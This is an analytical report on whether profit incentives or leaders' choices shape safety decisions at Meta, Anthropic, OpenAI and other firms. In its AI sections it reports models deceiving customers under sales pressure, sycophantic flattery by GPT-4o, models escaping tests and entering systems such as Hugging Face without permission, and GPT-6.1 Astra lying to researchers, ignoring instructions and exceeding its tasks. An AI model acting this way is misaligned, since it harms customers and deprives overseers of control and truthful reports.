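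Caskey and Ozel compared companies that had just met or narrowly beaten their forecasts with companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher in the first group. Those companies had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending, which can include safety training. The link was stronger where fewer workers belonged to unions and where injuries had less effect on what companies paid for insurance. Managers seem to have taken more risks with workers' safety when injuries cost the company less.

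Some bosses may simply be hard-driving, pushing for both more profit and faster work. That would link narrowly meeting forecasts with injuries even if the forecasts had no effect. This explanation fits less well with the results on insurance, unless such bosses also happen to work where injuries cost employers little.

A chief executive's pay gives her personal incentives. A *stock option* is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose that price and the current share price are both $100, and a hurried product launch has an even chance of raising the share price to $130 or lowering it to $60. Shareholders lose an average of $5 per share. The executive gains $30 per option if the launch succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, because she doesn't have to use the option. Her average gain is $15 per option, so she has a reason to approve a launch that is bad for shareholders and perhaps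 dangerous for customers.

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak tested this reasoning in *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), using companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies were more likely to have product safety problems that led to recalls when more of the chief executive's pay came in stock options. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, perhaps because they identified with the company and wanted to protect its reputation.

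Another possible explanation is that bold executives ask for options, or that boards eager for risk hire bold people and pay them in options. The study cannot rule this out because the options were not randomly assigned. The result for founders is more relevant to AI and platform companies, because founders run so many of them. If it holds at these companies, changing Zuckerberg's or Amodei's pay would affect safety less than changing a hired manager's would.

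### Commercial pressure on AI models

Companies increasingly let AI models deal with customers, so some decisions that a salesperson used to make now depend on how a model responds to its instructions. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, March 2026) tested eight models in simulated sales conversations. In one, a customer who took blood thinners asked about a supplement. In others, customers wanted investments, contracts or holidays, and the products that earned the seller most were the riskiest for the buyer.

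Petrova and Burden wrote 32 scenarios and ran each with five levels of commercial pressure. At the mildest level, they gave the model instructions with no commercial aim. At the most extreme, they told it that revenue was the only measure and that it should leave out any warning that might make a customer hesitate. Another AI model scored the conversations from 1, where the tested model protected the customer, to 10, where it fully followed the harmful instructions. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure.

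Under the most extreme instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had no such failures and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had them in 2% of conversations. Rates for the other six models ranged from 17% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 41% for Grok 4.1, made by Musk's xAI. Grok told the customer on blood thinners that the supplement had no known interactions. Most of the models failed no less often when the possible harm was severe.

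Claude Opus 4.5 also did the scoring, which could have biased the results in its favour. The researchers checked its scores against human judgements and other models' scores and found almost no such bias. Pressure was not the only cause of failure. In one of the worst conversations, a model from the French company Mistral helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria and deceive her parents about it, even though its instructions were to put customers' safety first.

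The study tests models, not company decisions. No executive at xAI or Anthropic chose what to tell the customer, and no developer's revenue depended on the answer. But the study shows that a business can get harmful sales talk from many models by asking them to bring in revenue, and that training can prevent this. How much effort to put into such training is a safety decision, and the companies evidently got different results. Their leaders' priorities might explain the difference, but so might their engineers' skill or the kind of customers they have. For example, a company that sells mainly to large businesses has more to lose if its model lies to those businesses' customers about medicines.

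## What documents and staff inside the companies show

Outsiders usually have to guess why a company changes course. Emails, budgets and planning papers written at the time can show which reasons managers weighed and who made the final decision. They are also more candid than most public statements, because the people writing them were trying to persuade colleagues instead of reporters or juries.

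### Meta's scam-advertising documents

The fullest recent set of internal documents is the one Reuters used for the articles that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted. Those articles cover much more than China. Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff wrote the documents over four years.

Late in 2024, Meta staff projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. Besides fraud, this category includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious medical products. Advertisements that showed clear signs of fraud earned Meta about $7 billion a year, and staff estimated that users saw 15 billion of them a day.

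Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that Meta later arrived at a lower figure because the estimate had counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to disclose it. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* quotes the company's complaint that the leaked papers give a "selective view", covering its efforts to measure the problem but leaving out much of what it did in response. Any leak may be selective, but Meta has the rest of the files and could publish the lower figure.

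Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company banned only those it rated at least 95% certain. Suppose 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent. Banning them all would remove about 90 fraudsters and 10 honest businesses, but under the 95% rule all 100 stay. If p is the chance of fraud, H the harm from leaving a fraudster in place and L the harm from banning an honest advertiser, a ban does more good than harm when

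pH > (1 − p)L.

A threshold of 95% is therefore right only if L is 19 times H. Some caution is reasonable, because a small business that loses its account may lose most of its customers, but a ratio of 19 to 1 is hard to defend if H includes the savings people lose. The ratio makes more sense if H counts only the harm to Meta, because the victims bear most of the loss.

The calculation is a little unfair to Meta, which could do something between banning advertisers and ignoring them. Advertisers bid against one another for space, and in 2024 Meta began charging suspected fraudsters more to win. Stone said that in tests this reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total advertising revenue. But Meta was more lenient with big customers. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes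 without being blocked.

According to a document from February 2025, Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take any action in the first half of that year that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Honest advertisements that the team blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit.

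Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Another of Meta's plans partly supports him. After presenting a strategy to Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives decided to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That drop of 2.8 percentage points is far more than 0.15%, so Meta could have made the cut under a hard limit only if legitimate advertisers had bought most of the space that scammers left.

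Staff also compared the revenue with the fines they expected, which were up to $1 billion. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", and a document from November 2024 stated that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them. Stone denied that this was company policy.

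These passages come about as close as a company does to writing down the incentive explanation. Meta's $9.89 billion charge over teenagers' mental health suggests that the forecast may turn out to be wrong, but managers can act only on the forecast they have. The papers also support a narrower claim from the advertising view, that a platform deals first with whatever upsets its advertisers. In 2022 Meta classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and well-known brands.

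However, competition and advertising cannot explain everything in the files. Google announced in 2020 that it would check the identity of all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's staff believed such checks worked and could introduce them in any country within six weeks. They put the cost at about $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8% of the company's revenue, from advertisers who failed the checks. Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Rob Leathern, who had run Meta's checks on political advertisers, had expected the company to extend them to all advertisers.

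In Taiwan, the government threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed all of its profits there, and Meta complied. Zuckerberg was in charge before and after, so the new penalty explains the change. But Google had adopted the verification checks without such a threat.

Meta's policy staff had planned to announce worldwide verification in early 2025, but the company postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. One document records that the leadership had changed its mind but gives no reason. Staff had prepared notes on the subject for Zuckerberg, but neither Reuters nor Stone could establish whether he received them.

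### Why the China team stopped work

The documents name Zuckerberg more directly in the decision about Chinese advertisers. In April 2024 staff warned the heads of Meta's safety operations that harm from China was growing and needed "significant investment". Meta set up a special team in response. The team had cut the share of revenue from China that came from banned ads from 19% to 9% when its work was paused after a "follow-up from Zuck".

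People who blame incentives can point to what staff wrote over the following months. In February 2025 managers gave up on bringing Chinese advertisements up to the standard of those from the rest of the world, and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm". In May staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited advertisements in a month. Most of the money came through large Chinese agencies whose accounts Meta protected from automatic removal. When someone asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for a tenth of the $28 million, and even then wanted to check that the staff in charge of advertising growth didn't object.

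Nobody needed Zuckerberg's permission to reason in this way. People well below him treated lost revenue as a sufficient argument against enforcement. (Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.)

Those who blame Zuckerberg can point to the order of events. Meta built the team and let it halve the problem while earning money from the same advertisers, so its incentives had not prevented enforcement. The work stopped only after he gave his view, and because he had voting control, no shareholder could have forced him to stop it. The cautious exchanges of 2025 all came later, when staff may have been following what they thought he wanted.

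But the more advertisements the team removed, the more revenue the company lost. While the team was removing few, a chief executive had little reason to take an interest. By the end of 2024 it was reducing revenue at a rate of about $1.8 billion a year, which any chief executive would have noticed.

The documents don't settle this, because Reuters could not learn what Zuckerberg said. He may have named revenue as his reason, or asked to have the same staff work on worse fraud elsewhere, as Stone says. It isn't known whether he had seen the 19% and 9% figures. Whoever wrote that the pause resulted from his follow-up may also have misunderstood him, or used his name to end an argument.

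Stone's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Lazarus reports that Stone claimed Meta had doubled its target for reducing scams and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by well over half in 15 months. But reports could have fallen worldwide even if the problem in China got worse.

The pause may not have caused all of the return to 16%, because Meta had also let in new Chinese agencies. Half of their $240 million in annual advertising broke Meta's rules. But a rise of seven percentage points is worth about $1.3 billion, so that $120 million explains little of the increase unless the agencies grew very fast. Meta stopped admitting new agencies again in late 2024 because so many misbehaved, which suggests that there was a limit to the misconduct it would accept for the revenue.

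### The 2018 change to Facebook's ranking

An earlier decision at Facebook shows that a leader's public reason can differ from the reasons in internal documents. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions" among friends and relatives and to reduce passive reading and watching. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Three weeks later he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. Zuckerberg, whose control of the company was secure, appeared to be giving up engagement for his users' good.

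Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal internal documents that complicate this account. The newspaper reported in 2021 that people had commented, liked and shared less throughout 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually stop using Facebook. The new formula gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how close the people were to each other. Without those adjustments, a holiday photograph with 100 likes would score 100, while a political insult with ten likes and ten long, angry comments would score 310.

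Facebook's researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread better. Lies and violent material were especially common among the posts that people reshared. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts merely because its software expected long chains of people to reshare them. Facebook had already made this change for health and civic topics. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg would test it more widely but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the new measure of interactions. Facebook told the Journal that its ranking was not the source of political division and that staff were working on its side effects.

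Incentives explain the original change fairly well, since comments and shares were falling and Facebook accepted a loss in time spent, which was high, to raise them. Incentives explain the slow response less well. Facebook reduced the value of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, and the Washington Post later reported that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content but used the site as much as before. The company had unnecessarily tolerated that part of the harm for more than two years. Managers had assumed that a safer ranking had to reduce engagement, and they could have tested this sooner.

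Evidence from later trials supports both accounts. In February 2026 a lawyer showed a Los Angeles jury a 2016 email in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent by 12% over three years. He answered, "we changed that," Good Morning America reports. The 2018 announcement supports his answer. But he also pressed the head of Instagram that year to meet Wall Street's expectations, according to MLex's coverage of an antitrust trial against Meta. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified at that trial that "growth is everything".

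A company can stop targeting time spent and still pursue engagement through other measures. In a question to Facebook, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2021) described teams that no longer worked to increase time spent but were still judged by the number of visits and growth in weekly users. The company replied that its goals and incentives were meant to build "the best app over the long term".

### The dispute over cosmetic-surgery filters

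The documents on Instagram's filters are more useful than those on China because they record the options, the arguments and who decided. In 2019 Instagram temporarily banned filters that mimic cosmetic surgery, and its executives then argued over whether to make the ban permanent.

Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes a document in which someone at Meta warned of "actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia", obsessive distress about one's looks. John Hegeman, a senior executive, objected that a blanket ban would make Meta less competitive in Asia. Andrew Bosworth, now chief technology officer, asked whether there was enough data to show harm, according to Rolling Stone India, and suggested that Zuckerberg might want to review the plan. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, warned that lifting the ban would look like "putting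 growth over responsibility" and that critics would be right to say so, according to emails shown in court and reported by The Jerusalem Post.

Meta had consulted 21 outside experts, according to a complaint by US states, or 18, according to lawyers at the Los Angeles trial. The Washington State Attorney General's Office quotes Instagram's head of public policy telling Zuckerberg that the experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms* reports the states' allegations that Zuckerberg was due to discuss the ban at a meeting in April 2020, that the meeting was cancelled the day before, and that he rejected the ban by email.

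Zuckerberg and Mosseri preferred to allow Instagram beauty filters but not recommend them to users. Internal emails described this option as "a notable well-being risk" that would affect growth less. Meta kept its ban on filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery. A Meta executive, a mother of two, wrote to Zuckerberg that she respected his decision but did not think it was "the right call" (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?*).

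In court in 2026, Zuckerberg said that removing the filters completely would have been too "paternalistic". The states' complaint attributes the same word to him in 2020, so this reason evidently predates the trial. According to the Daily Journal, he also told the jury that Meta had paused the filters after outsiders raised concerns about young girls. MLex (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless accused him of "personally" killing the ban.

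Bonta is a party to the case, but the emails support his claim that Zuckerberg made the decision. Meta executives gave opposite recommendations, so the company's incentives allowed either decision. A chief executive who worried more about girls' health and less about interfering with adults could have kept the ban.

The executives' jobs may explain some of their disagreement. Clegg was responsible for Meta's reputation and thought about how the decision would look, while those responsible for growth thought about losing users. Zuckerberg was responsible for both and chose a compromise. The phrase "lower impact on growth" shows that his reasons were partly commercial, even if he sincerely believed in letting people alter their own photographs.

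### Workshops and interviews with safety staff

A trial covers a few disputes at one company. Researchers who question staff directly can find out whether people elsewhere describe the same pressures.

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on six online workshops held in June and July 2022, in which 33 specialists listed obstacles to moderating content well, voted on the most important and then designed a better system. Only 18 of them had worked in the technology industry, at companies including Facebook, Twitter, Google and Discord. The others were mainly academics and people from non-profit organisations. Blackwell had worked at Facebook and Twitter, and she approached people in the industry whom she already knew, partly to protect them from employers who might have punished them for talking.

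The participants described a policy of "growth at all costs". Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that at Facebook "anything introduced to reduce harm also reduces engagement", while everyone else was trying to increase engagement. She added that performance reviews rewarded new features more than the slow work of supervising outside moderators. Another participant blamed the way venture capitalists fund platforms. Others pointed out that the cost of moderation is immediate, while its benefits build slowly and are hard to measure.

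Staff also complained about executives' personal influence. Del Harvey, who ran trust and safety at Twitter, recalled that friends of Dick Costolo, then its chief executive, told him users didn't need to block one another. Twitter replaced blocking with a weaker feature and reversed the change within about six hours. No financial incentive explains that decision, although the threat of losing angry users may explain the quick reversal.

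Blackwell groups the answers by theme and doesn't count how many people named business goals. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring frequency. It reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys.

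More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Staff said they had too few colleagues and too little time to test properly, and that leaders resisted safeguards that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups struggled more than large companies because they were trying to stay in business, which is consistent with the idea that spare money gives leaders more discretion.

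The three-quarters figure is the share of studies in which participants blamed business goals, not the share of staff who did. A study counts whether two of its participants made the complaint or all of them did. Most of the participants were in Western countries, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which sells AI, so they would have more reason to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

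People in almost any department think their work deserves more money, so the complaints would be stronger evidence if researchers had put the same questions to safety staff at organisations that don't seek profit. The review does contain one useful comparison over time. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more permanent jobs, routine tests and internal rules than earlier studies do, and staff often say that regulation, or the prospect of it, helped them win support. Companies wanted profit throughout, so safety work can evidently improve under that pressure when outside rules change.

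Staff are better witnesses to the targets and budgets they work under than to their leaders' motives. A researcher knows when the chief executive rejects her proposal, but she may never see the revenue forecast or legal advice he was given. In interviews, staff are therefore likely to overstate whichever cause they can see.

Some of these people testified in trials in 2026. A former executive in charge of responsible innovation at Meta said that Zuckerberg had shut out her concerns about the filters, but that employees generally meant well on safety, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. Another former insider told a federal jury that "you just cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids", according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. The former executive had direct experience of one decision, while the other insider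 was making a general judgment about his character, which no single refusal could establish.

Leaders may also know less than their staff suppose. ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026) reports that Mosseri testified in August at the federal trial in Oakland. He said it was "news to me" that Instagram employees had limited how much data on teenagers' safety reached him, according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is true, employees took his decisions as proof of indifference when their own colleagues had kept some of the evidence from him.

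## Why AI companies under similar pressure choose differently

A company's internal documents can show how its managers weighed their options, but not what a rival would have done in their place. OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared in this way because they build similar models, hire from the same small pool of researchers and rely on outside capital. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, called their record "almost a side-by-side experiment" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The comparison is imperfect because the companies have different customers and their staff chose which one to join.

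### What the safety ratings measure

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, whistleblower policies and plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities ("existential safety"). The institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C.

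| | Overall score | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |

The other four companies, three Chinese and one French, scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

All five companies in the table compete to build the best models, so competition alone cannot explain why Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI. Competition might explain why none of them earned better than a D+ for existential safety, since a serious effort there could mean slowing down. But the grades would also be low if nobody yet knew how to control systems that pose existential risks.

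The scores are a poor test of why companies differ, because some of the proposed causes are used to calculate them. The experts gave credit for a legal structure that protects safety from profit and for leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A company whose chief executive acknowledges these risks therefore scores higher even if it makes the same decisions as its rivals. The institute also had to accept companies' official reports without verifying them. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round, although he did not grade the companies.

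Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed only companies' written promises, scoring twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the software company Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. Some company under commercial pressure had already made each of these promises, so competition did not rule out any of them individually, though making all of them at once might still be too expensive.

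A company with a good framework can still have bad practices, as the researchers acknowledge. Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the chance that a single attempt will trick a model into helping with chemical weapons, which was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But such a gap may come from better engineering as much as from a leader's priorities. Decisions that required a company to give something up are better evidence of its leaders' priorities.

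### Anthropic holds back its first chatbot

Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences". ChatGPT became the product most people associate with AI, and Claude did not reach the public until March 2023.

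The convictions of Anthropic's founders are an obvious explanation for the difference, since they had left OpenAI because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. OpenAI had comparable technology and chose to release it.

But waiting was also easier for Anthropic than it would be now. It had no paying customers to lose, and its main early backers, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, both funded research on the dangers of AI. A start-up with few engineers might have struggled to serve millions of users. Amodei described the delay when asked whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, so he had a reason to present it as a sacrifice. Emails from 2022 discussing the expected loss of business would be better evidence than his account.

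### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made the opposite kind of choice in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened another part of the training that had kept flattery in check. A trial on a small share of users went well. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

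Waiting would probably have delayed a routine update by a few weeks. OpenAI's wish for satisfied users who come back can explain its choice not to wait, but advertising cannot, because ChatGPT carried no ads until 2026. Any company with subscribers and investors has the same wish. Conlon and Schwardmann found that all 102 models they tested favoured the user's first inclination, which also suggests that the temptation to please users is common to the industry.

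A critic of OpenAI's leaders can answer that more careful managers would have had a test for flattery ready, since Anthropic's researchers had published a study of the problem in 2023. But technology companies ordinarily trust a favourable trial over a few testers' unease, so the release is weak evidence about Altman in particular. OpenAI's later promise to block releases over such problems, even when user trials look good, is a more useful test of its intentions.

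### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon and revises its framework

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. These two decisions seem to contradict each other.

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 4% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. The company risked losing much more because the government also declared it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors. According to The Next Web, an appeals court upheld that designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

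Amodei's convictions explain the refusal fairly well. Anthropic also had selfish reasons to refuse. Many of its staff had joined because of its principles and might have left if it gave way, and private customers may trust a supplier that keeps to its terms under pressure. But its rivals wanted to keep their staff and customers too. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night that President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI said that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance, though it let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. xAI offered the military its models "without ideological constraints", as the Future of Life Institute notes. Because the Pentagon made similar demands of several companies and got different answers, its money cannot explain the difference, which must come from the companies' leaders, staff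 or other customers.

But Anthropic's refusal was narrow. When reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He added that such a use would not cross the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

Anthropic made a concession when it revised its framework. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced the company's ability to make the model safe. Under the new version, it will only consider a pause, depending on what competitors are doing. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that Anthropic stopping while others raced ahead would help nobody. The revised framework also commits Anthropic to outside reviews of its risk reports, and the institute's experts still graded it the best in the industry. But one expert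 thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

If Anthropic had kept its old promise, it could have lost its place at the frontier, and therefore the $65 billion that investors put in three months later. Some investors had also wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). He kept making them, so investors did not control everything he said.

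A single belief could explain both decisions. If Amodei thinks the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier, we would expect him to refuse particular misuses but never drop out of the race. A simpler account is that he will make a small sacrifice for his principles but not a ruinous one. The two accounts predict different choices only when refusing a misuse would lose Anthropic a large share of its revenue, and no such case is publicly known.

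The change in Amodei's decisions over time supports the incentive explanation. In 2022, when there was no race, he unilaterally held back a model. In 2026, he gave up the promise to do so. His stated fears had not lessened, but competition had become much fiercer. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which have different leaders, have also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally.

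### The price of refusing advertisements

Also in February 2026, Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no ads. OpenAI was about to start testing ads, and Anthropic made fun of the idea in Super Bowl commercials.

By a rough calculation, the promise not to run ads probably cost Anthropic little. OpenAI's advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday. If Claude has a tenth of ChatGPT's users and could earn as much from each, advertising would bring Anthropic $300 million a year, less than half a percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. For OpenAI, $3 billion is about 11% of revenue at its second-quarter rate.

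Anthropic's leaders may sincerely dislike advertising, but so did Altman. The companies' customers explain the difference well enough. A business that pays for Claude does not want its employees to see a competitor's advertisements, while OpenAI has to pay for its free users somehow. The promise would be stronger evidence of character if Anthropic kept it after its business sales collapsed. (It left itself room to change the policy, provided that it explains why.)

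### OpenAI slows its training

In August 2026 the companies seemed to swap roles. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help (Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, 2026).

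Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold, and staff had stopped many experiments until they could move them to better-protected computers. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total.

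OpenAI's finances gave it reasons to hurry. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. Anthropic had just announced that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

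Anyone relying on the usual portraits of a cautious Amodei and a reckless Altman would have expected the reverse. What had happened at each company fits their choices better. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test in July and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had also entered systems without permission during tests, but only after staff had accidentally given them internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

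OpenAI's own framework had also committed it to pausing development at the critical level (Fortune, 2026). California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its published framework, but OpenAI took in that much about every 20 minutes in the second quarter, so the fine can hardly have decided the matter. A second break-in could have led to far larger legal claims. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, so Anthropic's refusal to pause might have given OpenAI an excuse to continue, but OpenAI paused anyway.

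Keeping researchers was another motive. Four senior people working on safety or ethics had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more would have left without a pause, though he also considered the pause a sincere effort. Any chief executive would have wanted to prevent more departures. But the threat existed only because the researchers cared about safety, so this incentive came from the character of people below the chief executive.

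The pause did not prevent OpenAI from releasing its next product, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. Altman had said at the time that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level and describes stronger protections against misuse. Anthropic, Meta and Google all updated their leading models the same week, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

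Outsiders also cannot check whether safety was the only reason for a pause. Some of the commenters 刘 describes suspected that companies would use safety pauses to explain away training runs that had gone badly. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Less training would free some computing power for paying customers. But OpenAI had put its largest run on hold before that shortage, which came after the Astra release.

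### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI announced another pause in training its latest models (The Korea Herald, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*). Two days later, news outlets reported that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

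OpenAI gave up a model that was supposed to be much better at working without human help, which many business customers want. The loss was limited because the company had released three other GPT-6 models that month. By November 17, Gray Swan had published test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Altman's defenders can point out that OpenAI kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode and stopped a release because of how a model behaved. But Zuckerberg's argument about markets is strongest in this case. An agent that lies or opens applications without permission harms the customer who pays for it, so a chief executive who cared only about revenue could have made the same decision.

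OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, which was harmful in a way that users liked, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was dangerous in a way that customers would have hated. Self-interest explains both decisions, although OpenAI may also have learned from the first. The August pause is better evidence of restraint, because the likely victims of an escaped model are outsiders such as Hugging Face. The clearest evidence would be a refusal to release a model that customers wanted and that mainly endangered other people.

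### Whether the companies are becoming more alike

If shared incentives dominate, the companies' policies should grow more similar as competition intensifies. If leaders or founding cultures dominate, the policies should stay apart. An invented example shows how far this test can be trusted. Suppose one leader would like to test each model for 12 weeks and another for 4, while the market rewards 2 weeks. Each company's choice is

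choice = w × leader's preference + (1 − w) × what the market rewards,

where w is the leader's influence, from 0 to 1. If w is 0.5, the companies test for 7 weeks and 3 weeks. If competition cuts w to 0.25, they test for 4.5 and 2.5 weeks. The gap has halved, from 4 weeks to 2, because leaders matter half as much.

Now suppose the first company sells to banks, which reward 6 weeks of testing. With w at 0.25, it tests for 7.5 weeks and its rival still tests for 2.5. The leaders account for 2 weeks of that 5-week gap and the customers for the other 3. A lasting gap therefore does not prove that leaders matter.

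The actual record is mixed.

| Policy | What the companies have done | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic did so first, in 2023; OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have one | Together |
| Promising to pause alone | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped the promise | Together |
| Military work | The same four dropped earlier bans, but their limits differ | Mostly together |
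| Advertising in chatbots | OpenAI sells it; Anthropic refuses | Apart |
| Overall safety grade | Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F | Apart |

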